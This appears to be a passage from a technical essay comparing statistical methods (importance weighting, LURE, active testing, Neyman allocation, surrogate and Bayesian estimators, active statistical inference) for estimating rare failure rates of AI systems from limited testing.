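So far each prompt has gone back into the pool after its test. If the system always gives the same result on a prompt, testing it again adds no information, so testers usually draw without replacement. The simple weights then give an estimate that is too low, because they leave out the failures that earlier draws removed from the pool.

Farquhar and colleagues solve this by splitting the pool's failures into two groups. The tester can count the failures found so far exactly, and the next test estimates how many remain. For test number i, this gives

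aᵢ = f(xᵢ) / (N qᵢ) + (failures found in earlier tests) / N,

where N is the size of the pool and qᵢ is the probability with which the tester drew xᵢ from the prompts that remained. Every aᵢ is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. A plain average of them is unbiased too, but it gives early tests more influence than late ones, since a failure found early also appears in all the later terms. LURE averages them in proportions that remove this imbalance. The result is

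r̂ = (1/n) Σ vᵢ f(xᵢ), with

vᵢ = 1 + [(N − n)/(N − i)] · [ 1/((N − i + 1) qᵢ) − 1 ].

Under random testing, qᵢ is 1/(N − i + 1), so the second bracket is zero and every weight is 1. The weights are also all 1 once the tester has tested the whole pool, so the final estimate equals the exact rate. When the pool is much larger than the number of tests, vᵢ is close to the simple weight p/q.

Suppose a pool has four prompts and only prompt A fails, so the true failure rate is 25%. The tester runs two tests and favours A, selecting it with probability 1/2 on the first draw and each of the others with probability 1/6. If A isn't drawn first, its probability on the second draw is 3/5.

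| What happens | Probability | Raw failure share | Simple weights | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comes up first | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33.3% |
| A comes up second | 30% | 50% | 20.8% | 27.8% |
| A doesn't come up | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 40% | 18.75% | 25% |

LURE can't correct the bias of a rule that always picks the top-scoring input. Suppose such a rule runs 1,000 tests from a pool of 100,000 inputs and finds 50 failures, spread evenly over the tests. Every qᵢ is 1, so LURE estimates a failure rate of about 0.025%. The true rate is at least 0.05%, because the 50 failures already found make up that share of the pool.

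### How much precision does the weighting buy?

An unbiased estimate is only useful if its variance is small. For draws with replacement, the variance of a single weighted result is

Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) − r²,

and the variance of the estimate is this divided by n. Under random testing in the running example, the formula gives 0.000999. In the weighted campaign, the 80 flagged failures contribute 0.000031 and the 20 unflagged ones contribute 0.000400, for a total of 0.000430 after subtracting r². The variance is therefore only 2.3 times lower than under random testing, and the standard error falls from 0.1% to 0.066%. This is a small reward for a surrogate that put 80% of the failures into 2% of the pool.

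The 20 failures that the surrogate missed account for 93% of the sum. If the surrogate had flagged all 100 failures in a list of the same length, the variance would be 26 times lower than under random testing and the standard error would be 0.02%. Finding the last 20 failures improves the estimate's precision far more than finding the first 80.

The missed failures also affect how the estimates are spread. In a campaign of 1,000 tests, the number of unflagged failures that the tester happens to draw determines roughly where the estimate lands:

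| Unflagged failures drawn | Share of campaigns | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.28% |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 0.48% or more |

These estimates average 0.1%, as proved. But nine in ten campaigns draw no unflagged failure, and their estimates centre on 0.08%. When the variation among flagged draws is included, nearly 80% of all campaigns produce an estimate below the true rate, so a developer who runs only one will usually get a figure that is too low, even though the method is unbiased.

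A tester cannot detect this from the results. If the tester has drawn no unflagged failure, the spread of the weighted results gives a standard error of about 0.018%, but the true standard error is 0.066%. Even with an increase to 10,000 tests, there is still a 37% chance of drawing no unflagged failure. When that happens, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07% to 0.09% and typically excludes the true failure rate.

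A larger random reserve reduces the problem. In the table, the rest of the draws go to flagged prompts.

| Share of draws reserved for random testing | Weight, flagged | Weight, unflagged | Variance relative to random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 | 10 | 2.02 |
| 50% | 0.039 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.093 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, a reserve of 10% gives a worse estimate than random testing without the surrogate. The reserve has to be above about 20% to do better than random testing, and the best value is 79%.

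### The best selection probabilities

The best reserve share follows from a general formula. Let P(x) be the probability that input x fails, either because the system's behaviour varies between runs or because the tester doesn't know the result. The tester wants to choose q to minimise the expected value of the sum in the variance formula, which is

Σ p(x)² P(x) / q(x),

subject to the selection probabilities adding up to 1. Shifting a tiny amount of probability to an input lowers the sum by p²P/q² per unit. At the minimum, no shift from one input to another can help, so p²P/q² must be the same for every input. The best selection probability is therefore proportional to

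p(x) √P(x).

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) derive this result in *Needle in a Haystack* for a wide range of performance measures, with the expected squared loss in place of P(x). Sawade and colleagues had earlier found a similar result for an estimate that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tests.

In the running example, 4% of flagged prompts fail and 0.02% of unflagged ones do. The square roots of these rates are 0.2 and 0.0143, so the tester should draw each flagged prompt 14 times as often as each unflagged one. Unflagged prompts are 49 times as common, so they should still get 78% of the draws. The variance is then 3.1 times lower than under random testing. No other selection probabilities give a lower variance unless the tester can tell prompts apart within each group.

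If the tester leaves out the square root and draws in proportion to p(x)P(x), the sum becomes r × Σ p(x), which equals r, and the variance is r − r², the same as in random testing. Even a surrogate with perfectly accurate probabilities would then bring no gain, as long as it gave every input some chance of failing. The rule would test inputs that are unlikely to fail so rarely that the large weights on their failures would cancel the benefit.

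If the tester already knows which inputs fail, P(x) is 1 or 0 and the variance falls to zero. In the running example, the rule would draw only from the 100 failing prompts, each test would fail and have a weight of 0.001, and the estimate would be exactly 0.1% after one test. Farquhar and colleagues prove the same for LURE. But to set those probabilities, the tester would need to know the number of failures, which already gives the failure rate. The cross-entropy method tries to approach this ideal over several rounds of testing.

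The best probabilities differ sharply from those that a variance-seeking rule would favour:

| Surrogate's failure probability P | Outcome variance, P(1 − P) | Square root of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.97 |

Suppose one input has a 95% chance of failing and another has a 5% chance. Their outcome variances are equal, but to estimate the failure rate, the tester should draw the first more than four times as often as the second. The best sampling probabilities also depend on how common each input is, while predictive variance does not. Even for training, where uncertainty is a more natural guide, uncertainty sampling did worse than simple random sampling on some datasets, as Imberg, Jonasson and Axelson-Fisk (2020) found in *Optimal Sampling in Unbiased Active Learning*.

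### From spam filters to active testing

Early experiments showed how much the estimate's accuracy depends on the surrogate. Sawade and colleagues used a classifier's own confidence to decide which of its predictions to check. For a spam filter that got 2.45% of emails wrong, 70 weighted tests estimated the error rate about as accurately as 200 random ones. They then tried naive Bayes, a simple classifier that is often extremely confident when it is wrong. The rule rarely selected those confident mistakes, and the weighted estimate was less accurate than the one from random testing. These mistakes correspond to the unflagged failures in the running example.

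Marchant and Rubinstein worked on much rarer events. Most of their test pools contained pairs of database records, and a classifier had to decide whether the two records described the same thing. The most extreme pool had 676,267 pairs, with one true match for every 3,381 non-matches. They sorted the pairs into 256 groups by the classifier's score, drew pairs using a version of the best selection probabilities, and updated the probabilities as labels came in. A floor kept the probabilities above zero wherever an error was possible.

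They mainly estimated the F1 score, which combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches that the classifier finds, and so depends heavily on the rare class. On a pool with one match per 1,075 non-matches, the mean squared error of random testing was at least ten times that of the weighted methods. After 2,000 labels, their method was best or tied for best on six of seven pools. Random testing was competitive where the classes were less unbalanced.

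This is good evidence that weighting can work at rates near one in a thousand, but the circumstances were favourable because the tester could tell from the classifier's scores roughly where the matches were before labelling anything. When the scores were accurate, a version that never updated its probabilities did about as well. A tester looking for unknown failures of a chatbot may not have comparable scores.

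Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, gave the approach its current name and combined LURE with a separate surrogate. The surrogate predicts the right answer for each input, and the tester draws inputs in proportion to the loss that the tested model would then be expected to suffer. For a model that predicts numbers, with squared error as the loss, the selection probability is proportional to

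(model's prediction − surrogate's mean)² + surrogate's predictive variance.

Predictive variance is thus only one of two terms in the rule. An input can also have a high selection probability because the surrogate predicts with high confidence that the model is wrong.

In tests on image classifiers, drawing images in proportion to the classifier's predictive entropy, a measure of how undecided it is, and taking a plain average clearly overestimated the loss. LURE removed this bias. With an ensemble of networks as the surrogate, it required about a quarter as many labels as random testing for the same precision on two simpler sets of images, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The reduction in labels was similar for estimating accuracy instead of loss. Classifiers like these misclassify at least several per cent of images, so these results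 don't carry over directly to rare failures.

The method did worse than random testing when Kossen and colleagues trained a standard network on only 250 Fashion-MNIST images and selected tests by the network's own predictive entropy. They think this happened because such networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly. Using a surrogate whose predictions could differ from the network's fixed the problem. The best surrogate was a random forest, a completely different kind of model that takes little compute. It helped because its mistakes differed from the network's. On CIFAR-100, the tested network underestimated its loss on some images by orders of magnitude, and an ensemble corrected most of these underestimates. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum selection probability, so that a badly calibrated surrogate couldn't produce unlimited weights.

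They found that a popular rule for choosing training data, which selects inputs whose uncertainty more data could remove, did worse than even the simple entropy rule. Failures that occur at random in some runs and not others are of little use for training, but they still count towards the failure rate.

### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every test is impractical when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues reduced the compute needed by putting a small number of randomly chosen, labelled examples into a language model's prompt and using that model as a fixed surrogate for the whole campaign. The tester draws inputs on which the surrogate and the tested model disagree most, and applies LURE.

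The experiments covered Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or a forum post is hate speech. The pools held between 2,200 and 10,000 texts, of which up to 400 were labelled. The squared error was typically 25% to 50% lower than under random testing, with a median reduction of 32%. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked for testing the 70-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the method still helped in most settings, but not when testing the strongest configuration of the 70-billion-parameter model.

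Two of the variations are especially relevant to failure rates. In the first, Berrada and colleagues selected inputs using only the surrogate's predictions, without first running the tested model on the whole pool, and the method still worked well. This matters if running the tested model is the main expense. In the second, the right answers were already known and the aim was to run the tested model fewer times. Weighted selection beat random selection on three of the four tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth.

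The method failed in one setting, where a 70-billion-parameter surrogate selected tests for a model of the same size on film reviews. Wrong labels caused the failure. Of the 45 reviews on which the model's loss was highest, 75% had the wrong label. Both models gave the right answer a high probability on such reviews, so the selection probabilities were low and the weights high, and each wrong label that the tester drew added a large error to the estimate. Removing the high-loss reviews fixed the problem. The same thing can happen with rare failures. In the running example, if a judge wrongly marks a single unflagged pass as a failure, the estimate rises by 0.2 percentage points, twice the true failure rate.

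Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single campaign using the bootstrap, in which the tester repeatedly resamples the weighted results and measures how much the estimate varies. Their approximate 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 tests. However, they measured average loss, to which every text contributes. When failures are rare, the tester may draw few or none of the ones that matter most, and the bootstrap can only resample those drawn. In the running example, it would miss the main source of error in nine out of ten campaigns.

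### Fixing the number of tests in each group

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu and colleagues tried to extend the LURE approach to models that write out full answers. Neither of their two versions beat random testing on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights on individual tests. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model, the question gets a low selection probability and then a very large weight.

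Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups called strata and tests a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs in each. The estimate is the average of the failure rates found in the strata, weighted by each stratum's share of the pool. This is still importance weighting, because if the tester runs n_h tests in a stratum of N_h inputs, each test stands for N_h/n_h inputs. But all the tests in a stratum have the same weight, and the number of tests in each stratum no longer varies by chance.

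Statistician Jerzy Neyman's allocation gives the lowest variance. It makes n_h, the number of tests in a stratum, proportional to N_h S_h, where N_h is the number of prompts in the stratum and S_h is the standard deviation of their results. For pass/fail results with failure rate P, S_h is √(P(1 − P)), which is almost √P when failures are rare, so Neyman allocation nearly matches the best selection probabilities. In the running example, it assigns 219 tests to flagged prompts and 781 to the rest, and the variance is again about 3.1 times lower than under random testing. Stratifying doesn't solve the problem of the 20 missed failures, because each test of an unflagged prompt now represents 125 prompts.

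To form the strata, Liu and colleagues had a smaller model answer every question ten times and grouped the questions by how much the answers differed in meaning. They set n_h in proportion to

N_h · ( √(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75 ),

where p_h is the average share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than under random testing. Their method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels for the same precision. For instance, 22 labels did the work of 30 when GPT-5.4 Nano served as the surrogate for GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

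These gains are modest, and better allocation would hardly increase them. On one benchmark, the error was 83.7% of the error from random testing, and an ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations would have lowered that to 82.8%. Any large improvement has to come from strata that separate failures from passes more cleanly.

The constant 0.75 also makes the formula unsuitable for rare failures. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum gets more than 1.67 times as many tests relative to its size as any other. If p_h were set to the true failure rates in the running example, the formula would assign only about 25 of the 1,000 tests to flagged prompts, and the variance would be just 17% lower than under random testing.

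A tester without a surrogate to supply the standard deviations can estimate them from a small pilot, but this is risky when failures are rare. In 98% of campaigns, a pilot of 100 unflagged prompts contains no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns no further tests to the unflagged prompts. This in effect reduces their selection probability to zero, and the estimated failure rate settles at around 0.08%.

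Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, measured the effect on a classifier of online comments whose error rate ranged from 31% where it was least confident to 2% where it was most confident. With 2,000 labels, two methods that treated the estimated standard deviations as exact had 16 and 34 times the squared error of the ideal allocation. Giving every stratum the same number of tests raised the squared error only 21% above the ideal. Their own method draws a plausible variance for each stratum at random, based on the results so far, and runs the next test where it would reduce the error most if those variances were correct. A stratum with few tests sometimes gets a high variance, so the method keeps returning to it, and its squared error was within 8% of the ideal.

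*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) has a simpler safeguard: add half an error and half a correct answer to each pilot before calculating the standard deviation. If all 100 unflagged pilot tests passed and four of the 100 flagged ones failed, this method would assign about 95% of the remaining tests to unflagged prompts. The ideal is 78%, but testing too many unflagged prompts is safer than testing too few. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend a minimum number of tests in every stratum.

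Changing the allocation as results come in reintroduces a little of the bias that comes from returning to where failures turned up. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased when the allocation is set in advance, while Morikawa and colleagues prove only that theirs converges to the true rate as the number of tests grows. A tester who runs a pilot can avoid the bias by counting the pilot's failures exactly, as LURE does with earlier tests, and using only the later tests to estimate the failures in the rest of each stratum.

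## Can the surrogate's own predictions supply the failure rate?

Importance weighting uses the surrogate only to choose the tests. In the running example, the surrogate also has a prediction for each of the 99,000 or so prompts that nobody tested, and the weighted estimate ignores them. The alternative is to estimate the failure rate from the predictions themselves. If P(x) is the surrogate's predicted probability that the system fails on input x, the surrogate average is

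r̂ = Σ p(x) P(x), summed over all inputs x.

For prompts already tested, the tester can use the real result in place of the prediction. The formula contains no selection probabilities, so it works with any selection rule, including one that always picks the top-scoring prompt.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a 4% chance of failure for each of the 2,000 flagged prompts and 0 for all the others. The surrogate average is then 0.02 × 4% = 0.08%, while the true rate is 0.1%. The error is always the average of P(x) − f(x) over the operating distribution. Here, it comes from the 20 failures that the surrogate missed. More tests reduce this error only if they change the predictions.

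### Bayesian quadrature and active surrogate estimators

If the surrogate is a Gaussian process fitted directly to the results, the surrogate average is called Bayesian quadrature. With a prior mean of zero, the estimate is a weighted sum of the results y, with weights

zᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹, where zᵢ = Σ p(x) k(x, xᵢ), summed over all inputs x.

The weights depend on where the tests are, not on how the tester chose them. In the earlier example of inputs spread evenly on a line from 0 to 1, with a length-scale of 0.3, tests at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 get weights of 0.37, 0.44 and 0.19. The test at 1.0 gets the smallest weight because it represents inputs on only one side. Bayesian quadrature therefore partly corrects for the maximum-variance rule's tendency to place tests at the edges. If the system fails at 0.2 and passes at the other two, the estimated failure rate is 37%.

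Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, note that Bayesian quadrature can be far more accurate than random sampling in a few dimensions but works poorly in many. They replace its Gaussian process with a neural network that predicts the right answer to each input, like the surrogate in their earlier work on active testing. Their estimate is the tested model's expected loss under these predictions, averaged over the whole pool. They choose test inputs where more data would change the network's predictions, giving extra weight to those where the tested model's loss may be high.

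In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 2,000 handwritten digits with all the sevens removed, then estimated its loss on 60,000 digits that included sevens. The surrogate hadn't seen any sevens at first either, but they retrained it regularly as labels came in. Averaging its predictions gave a more accurate estimate than either random testing or LURE. LURE's error occasionally jumped when the tester drew an ambiguous or mislabelled digit. Without retraining, both the surrogate average and LURE did badly.

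In another experiment, the tested image classifiers were trained on 40,000 images of the same kind as those in the pool. The surrogate average was again more accurate than LURE, even though it used no test labels and LURE used up to 50. Its error was close to the sampling error of the 2,000-image pool. Kossen and colleagues left the surrogate fixed because they had found that retraining it on so few extra labels made no noticeable difference.

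That is an impressive result for an average loss, but it relied on 40,000 labelled examples from the right distribution. A tester looking for unknown failures of a chatbot has nothing comparable. In the digits experiment, Kossen and colleagues also measured the sources of the error at the start of testing. About 0.03% of it came from the finite pool and the limits of what the network could represent, and almost all the rest came from imperfect training.

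### Why a Bayesian would not correct for selection

It may seem suspicious that the surrogate average ignores how the tester chose the tests. The justification comes from Bayes's rule. Let h be one candidate description of how the system behaves on every input. After n tests, its posterior probability is proportional to

prior(h) × Π s(xᵢ | record so far) × L(yᵢ | xᵢ, h), multiplied over the n tests,

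where s is the probability that the selection rule picked input xᵢ, and L is the probability of the result yᵢ if h is true. The rule sees only the recorded inputs and results, so s has the same value for every h. It therefore cancels when the analyst scales the probabilities to add up to 1. Two testers with the same prior and the same record must reach the same conclusion, even if one chose prompts at random and the other went back to wherever failures turned up. The same reasoning covers a tester who stops at the first failure.

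Importance weighting breaks this principle because the estimate depends on how the tester chose the prompts, as well as on the results. Suppose two testers both run 510 flagged prompts, of which 20 fail, and 490 unflagged prompts, all of which pass. The first tester reserved half the draws for random testing, so each failure has a weight of 0.039 and the estimate is 0.08%. The second reserved 80% and happened to draw an unusually large number of flagged prompts, so each failure has a weight of 0.093 and the estimate is 0.19%. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, give this as one reason for avoiding importance sampling, and credit the objection to the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, who raised it in 1987.

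The example counts against simple weights more than against correcting for selection in general. Both testers could compute the failure share in each group, weight it by the group's share of the pool, and get 0.08%. But the objection still shows that an unbiased method can give a poor answer for the data at hand. Defenders of weighting reply that it is right on average whatever the system is like, while the Bayesian argument depends on two premises that can fail.

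One premise is that the choice of tests depends only on recorded data. A red-teamer who privately tries ten prompts and submits only the one that caused a failure violates this premise, because the choice depended on nine unrecorded results. An automated selection rule with a complete log satisfies it.

The other premise, that the model's prior and likelihood describe the system well, is much harder to satisfy.

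### What happens when the model is wrong

In the example on a line, the Gaussian process's estimate of 37% has a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 28% to 47%. But the tests showed only that the system fails at 0.2 and passes at 0.6 and 1.0. If the failures form a single stretch around 0.2, that stretch could cover anywhere from almost none to almost 60% of the line. The interval is narrow because the kernel assumes that results change smoothly over a distance of about 0.3. Since the variance doesn't depend on the results, the interval would be just as wide if all three tests had passed.

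A wrong model can also bring back the selection bias. Suppose the chance of failure at position x is x², so the true failure rate is one third, and the surrogate is a straight line. The maximum-variance rule for a straight line puts its tests at 0, where the system always passes, and at 1, where it always fails. The fitted line is then P(x) = x, and its average is one half, however many tests the tester runs. With random tests, the best-fitting straight line is x − 1/6. This line also has the wrong shape, but its average is exactly one third because least squares makes the errors cancel over the sampled inputs.

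Sloman and colleagues measured this effect in simulations where the true curve was also quadratic. Adaptively chosen tests gave good predictions sooner than random ones when the model could represent the curve. But when the model was a straight line, they gave worse predictions than random tests, and the gap grew as the true curve departed further from a line. Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of people choosing between gambles, using a standard economic model that didn't match how the simulated people decided.

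In the simulations with curves, assuming a noise standard deviation ten times as large removed almost all of the disadvantage. It did so even with the original list of tests, so the benefit came from the model's wider predictions rather than from better choices of tests. However, a model that assumes this much noise learns less from each test.

A Gaussian process can bend in ways that a straight line can't, so with enough tests everywhere it should find the shape of the curve. For rare failures, the more serious problem is the regions with few tests, where the prior supplies most of the answer. In the earlier example of an unexplored region that covers half the pool, with a predicted mean of 0 and a failure threshold of 1, the number of failures that the surrogate implies depends on its standard deviation:

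| Standard deviation | Failure probability | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 2 |
| 0.32 | 0.1% | about 50 |
| 0.40 | 0.6% | 310 |

A tester could hardly tell from a set of passing tests whether 0.25 or 0.40 is the better value, but the number of failures they imply differs by a factor of nearly 200. The calculation also assumes that a bell curve is accurate three or four standard deviations from its centre, where the tester has little or no data to check it.

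### Bounding the error

Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, use the surrogate's uncertainty at each input to compute an interval for the failure rate. They estimate the rate as the share of use where P, the surrogate's predicted probability of failure, is above 1/2. Under the surrogate's model, the probability of misclassifying an input is the smaller of P and 1 − P. Let e be the average of this probability over the operating distribution, which is the expected share of use misclassified under that model.

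By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times its average. The misclassified share therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20e. The estimate can't be off by more than the misclassified share, so the estimate plus or minus 20e has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate if the surrogate's probabilities are right.

In the running example, no prompt has a predicted failure probability above one half, so the estimated failure rate is zero. The expected misclassified share is 0.08%, and the interval runs from 0 to 1.6%. This interval contains the true rate, but 1,000 random tests with no failures would have given a tighter upper limit of 0.3%.

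On benchmarks with true failure rates between 0.7% and 50%, Sorokin and Rao found that the interval always contained the true rate, and that the actual error was usually at least ten times smaller than the interval implied. The interval is therefore cautious when the surrogate is roughly right, but it does not account for confident mistakes, because a failure region where P is zero adds nothing to its width. Sorokin and Rao warn that the results depend heavily on the choice of kernel and prior mean.

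### Running the real system where the surrogate is unsure

Booth and Renganathan spend part of the budget on repairing the surrogate's errors. Their method has two stages:

1. Draw a very large sample of inputs from the operating distribution.
2. Train a Gaussian process with tests near the estimated failure boundary. After every ten tests, count the sampled inputs that it predicts will fail.
3. Stop when the estimated failure rate has changed by less than one standard error twice in a row, where the standard error is the one due to the size of the sample.
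4. Spend the remaining tests on the sampled inputs where the surrogate's failure probability is closest to one half.
5. Report the share of the sample that fails, using real results where they exist and the updated surrogate's pass/fail predictions elsewhere.

The method ends the first stage early because extra tests along the boundary soon do little to improve the surrogate. In one two-dimensional example, the surrogate's estimate was about as good after 100 tests as after 150.

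They tried the method on four mathematical functions with two to six inputs, failure rates between 0.001% and 0.043%, and budgets of 150 to 600 tests. On three of the four, the method was more accurate than spending the whole budget on the boundary and relying on the surrogate. On the fourth, the simplest, the two did about equally well. The median estimate from importance sampling was usually right, but its estimates varied far more from one campaign to the next. It drew its tests from a distribution fitted to the surrogate's predicted failures, so any failures that the surrogate missed had large weights.

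The rarest of these failures has a rate of one in 100,000, which the method estimated well with 600 tests, while random testing would need about ten million. However, these functions have few inputs and informative scores, and the method requires at least ten observed failures before the first stage can end. Booth and Renganathan also tried training the surrogate only on inputs drawn from the operating distribution, as a tester with just logged prompts would have to. The surrogate started out so poor that the later tests did not correct it.

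In a simulation of air flowing around a wing, where each run took nearly half an hour, two separate campaigns of 500 tests gave failure rates of 0.0337% and 0.0343%. The paper presents this agreement as a sign that the method is well calibrated. The agreement suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on the random choice of starting tests, but two campaigns that use the same kind of surrogate could both miss the same failure region.

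The method corrects the surrogate only where it is unsure, so its confident errors remain. In the running example, the surrogate is least sure about the flagged prompts, which fail 4% of the time. A tester who ran all 1,000 tests on them would find about 40 failures. The surrogate predicts a pass for every untested prompt, so the reported rate would be 0.04%. Testing all 2,000 flagged prompts would raise it to 0.08%, but would still miss the 20 unflagged failures. Booth and Renganathan also restrict the method to systems that always give the same result on the same input, which rules out most chatbots as people normally use them.

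### Adding a weighted correction to the predictions

A tester can instead start from the surrogate average and use weighted tests to estimate its error. The combined estimate is

r̂ = Σ p(x) P(x) + (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) [ f(xᵢ) − P(xᵢ) ],

where the first sum covers all inputs, the second covers the n tests, and w is the importance weight p/q. Each test now measures how far the prediction was from the result.

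To prove that the estimate is unbiased, take the expected value of one term in the second sum:

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · [ f(x) − P(x) ] = r − Σ p(x) P(x).

Adding the surrogate average gives exactly r. The proof requires no assumptions about P, so it holds even if the surrogate is completely wrong, as long as every input the surrogate might have got wrong has some chance of being selected.

A bad surrogate makes the estimate less precise. Suppose it predicts a 50% chance of failure for every prompt in the running example, and the tester draws half the tests from the flagged prompts, as before. The surrogate's predictions average 50%, the correction averages −49.9%, and the estimate still averages 0.1%. But its standard error after 1,000 tests is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.066 points for weighting without predictions.

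The tester must also fix the prediction P(xᵢ) before seeing the result at xᵢ. A noise-free Gaussian process refitted to all the results would match every one of them, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would again be the surrogate average. To update the surrogate during the campaign, the tester can compute a combined estimate for each test alone, using the predictions as they stood before that test, and average these estimates at the end. Each estimate is unbiased given the earlier tests and their results, so the average is unbiased too.

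In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) use this estimator but draw tests slightly differently. They toss a weighted coin for each input in the pool to decide whether to test it, so the number of tests varies a little around the budget. They note that the estimator is essentially the same as a 1990s estimator for missing data. With equal selection probabilities, it becomes prediction-powered inference, a recent method for combining a few random labels with many machine predictions.

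### Why it barely helps in the running example

With draws from the pool, the variance of the combined estimate is 1/n times

Σ p(x)² [ f(x) − P(x) ]² / q(x) − ( r − Σ p(x) P(x) )².

The table gives this variance per draw for the half-and-half campaign, with predictions of 4% for flagged prompts and 0 for the others.

| Part of the variance, in units of 10⁻⁴ | Weighting alone | With predictions |
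|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts | 0.314 | 0.301 |
| Unflagged prompts | 4.000 | 4.000 |
| Square of the average, subtracted | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Total | 4.304 | 4.301 |

The total falls by less than a tenth of one per cent. Almost all of it still comes from the 20 missed failures, and a prediction of 0 gives the tester no information about them. Predicting the correct average, 0.02%, instead of 0 would make no visible difference either. Most campaigns still produce an estimate near 0.08%.

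Even if the surrogate misses no failures, its predictions help much less when failures are rare. If the tester chooses prompts at random and the predicted probabilities are accurate, the predictions reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction no larger than the highest probability the surrogate predicts. If that probability is 4%, the variance falls by at most 4%, and in the running example it falls by about 3%. The reduction can be much larger for common outcomes. For example, if half the people in a survey approve of a policy, and a model correctly gives half the respondents a 90% chance of approving and the other half a 10% chance, its predictions cut the variance by 64%. To get a similar reduction for rare failures, the surrogate would have to identify individual prompts that are more likely to fail than to pass.

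### How much testing active statistical inference saves

The published reductions in labeling are mostly for common outcomes. Zrnic and Candès used survey data on how Americans judged the two presidential candidates' messaging after the 2020 election, census data on age and income, and protein data with structure predictions from AlphaFold. The table shows how many fewer labels their method needed for a confidence interval of the same width.

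| Quantity | Saving over random labels alone | Saving over random labels with the same predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Link between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

In the approval and protein examples, most of the saving came from the predictions, and carefully choosing which items to label added a smaller amount. When failures are rare, most of the saving from predictions disappears, so the headline figures of 70% to 85% are a poor guide to what AI testers should expect.

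The best selection probability for the combined estimate is proportional to p(x) times the typical size of the prediction error, which is p(x) √(P(1 − P)) if the surrogate's probabilities are accurate. An input with a 95% chance of failing no longer needs more tests than an equally common one with a 5% chance, because the prediction already accounts for most of its expected contribution. This is a kind of uncertainty sampling, since P(1 − P) is the outcome variance, but it also accounts for how common each input is and selects inputs randomly.

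For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès use a simpler measure of uncertainty, the smaller of P and 1 − P. When P is near one half, this behaves much like the square root. When failures are rare, it equals P, and choosing tests by P brings no gain over random testing, as with weighting alone. In the running example, with accurate probabilities for both groups, the rule would send 80% of the tests to flagged prompts, although the best share is about 22%.

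They recommend mixing the rule with uniform sampling, which works like the random reserve. An even mix, their default when tests are run one after another, would reduce the variance by a factor of 2.7 compared with random testing, and the best possible rule would reduce it by a factor of 3.1.

The quality of the model matters too. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten people, choosing labels by the model's uncertainty did worse than choosing them at random with the same predictions. When they updated the model after every 100 responses, choosing by uncertainty needed about 30% fewer labels than random choice for Biden's approval and 35% fewer for Trump's.

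Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, address this weakness by choosing how far to move from the uncertainty rule towards uniform sampling. They estimate the size of the model's errors from an initial batch of labels, then pick the mix of the two rules with the lowest predicted variance, allowing for error estimates that may be wrong. They prove that with enough data, and if the error estimates become accurate, the result is at least as precise as using either rule alone.

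Their preferred mixture multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of adding them. Halfway between a rule proportional to P and a uniform rule, the selection probability is proportional to √P, which is nearly the best possible choice when failures are rare.

They also tested the method on texts that GPT-4o had labelled for political bias, politeness and misinformation, stating its confidence in each label. Using that confidence to choose texts for human checking often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident and some texts had a tiny chance of selection. The robust version was essentially never worse than random choice, and sometimes much better. When failures are rare, though, the initial batch is a weak point. If it contains 100 random prompts from the running example, there is a 90% chance that none of them fails, in which case the batch doesn't show where the surrogate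 makes mistakes.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a smooth curve that converts an uncertainty score into a selection probability. OPAL (Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels) uses the curve that minimises the estimated variance within the budget. Because the curve is smooth, a single inaccurate score can't produce an extreme weight.

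They used it to compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below the age of 40. A classifier's readings of chest X-rays served as the predictions, and radiologists' labels covered 10% to 20% of the patients. Random labeling would have needed up to nearly three times as many labels to reach the same precision. The result was also more precise than with the earlier uncertainty rule.

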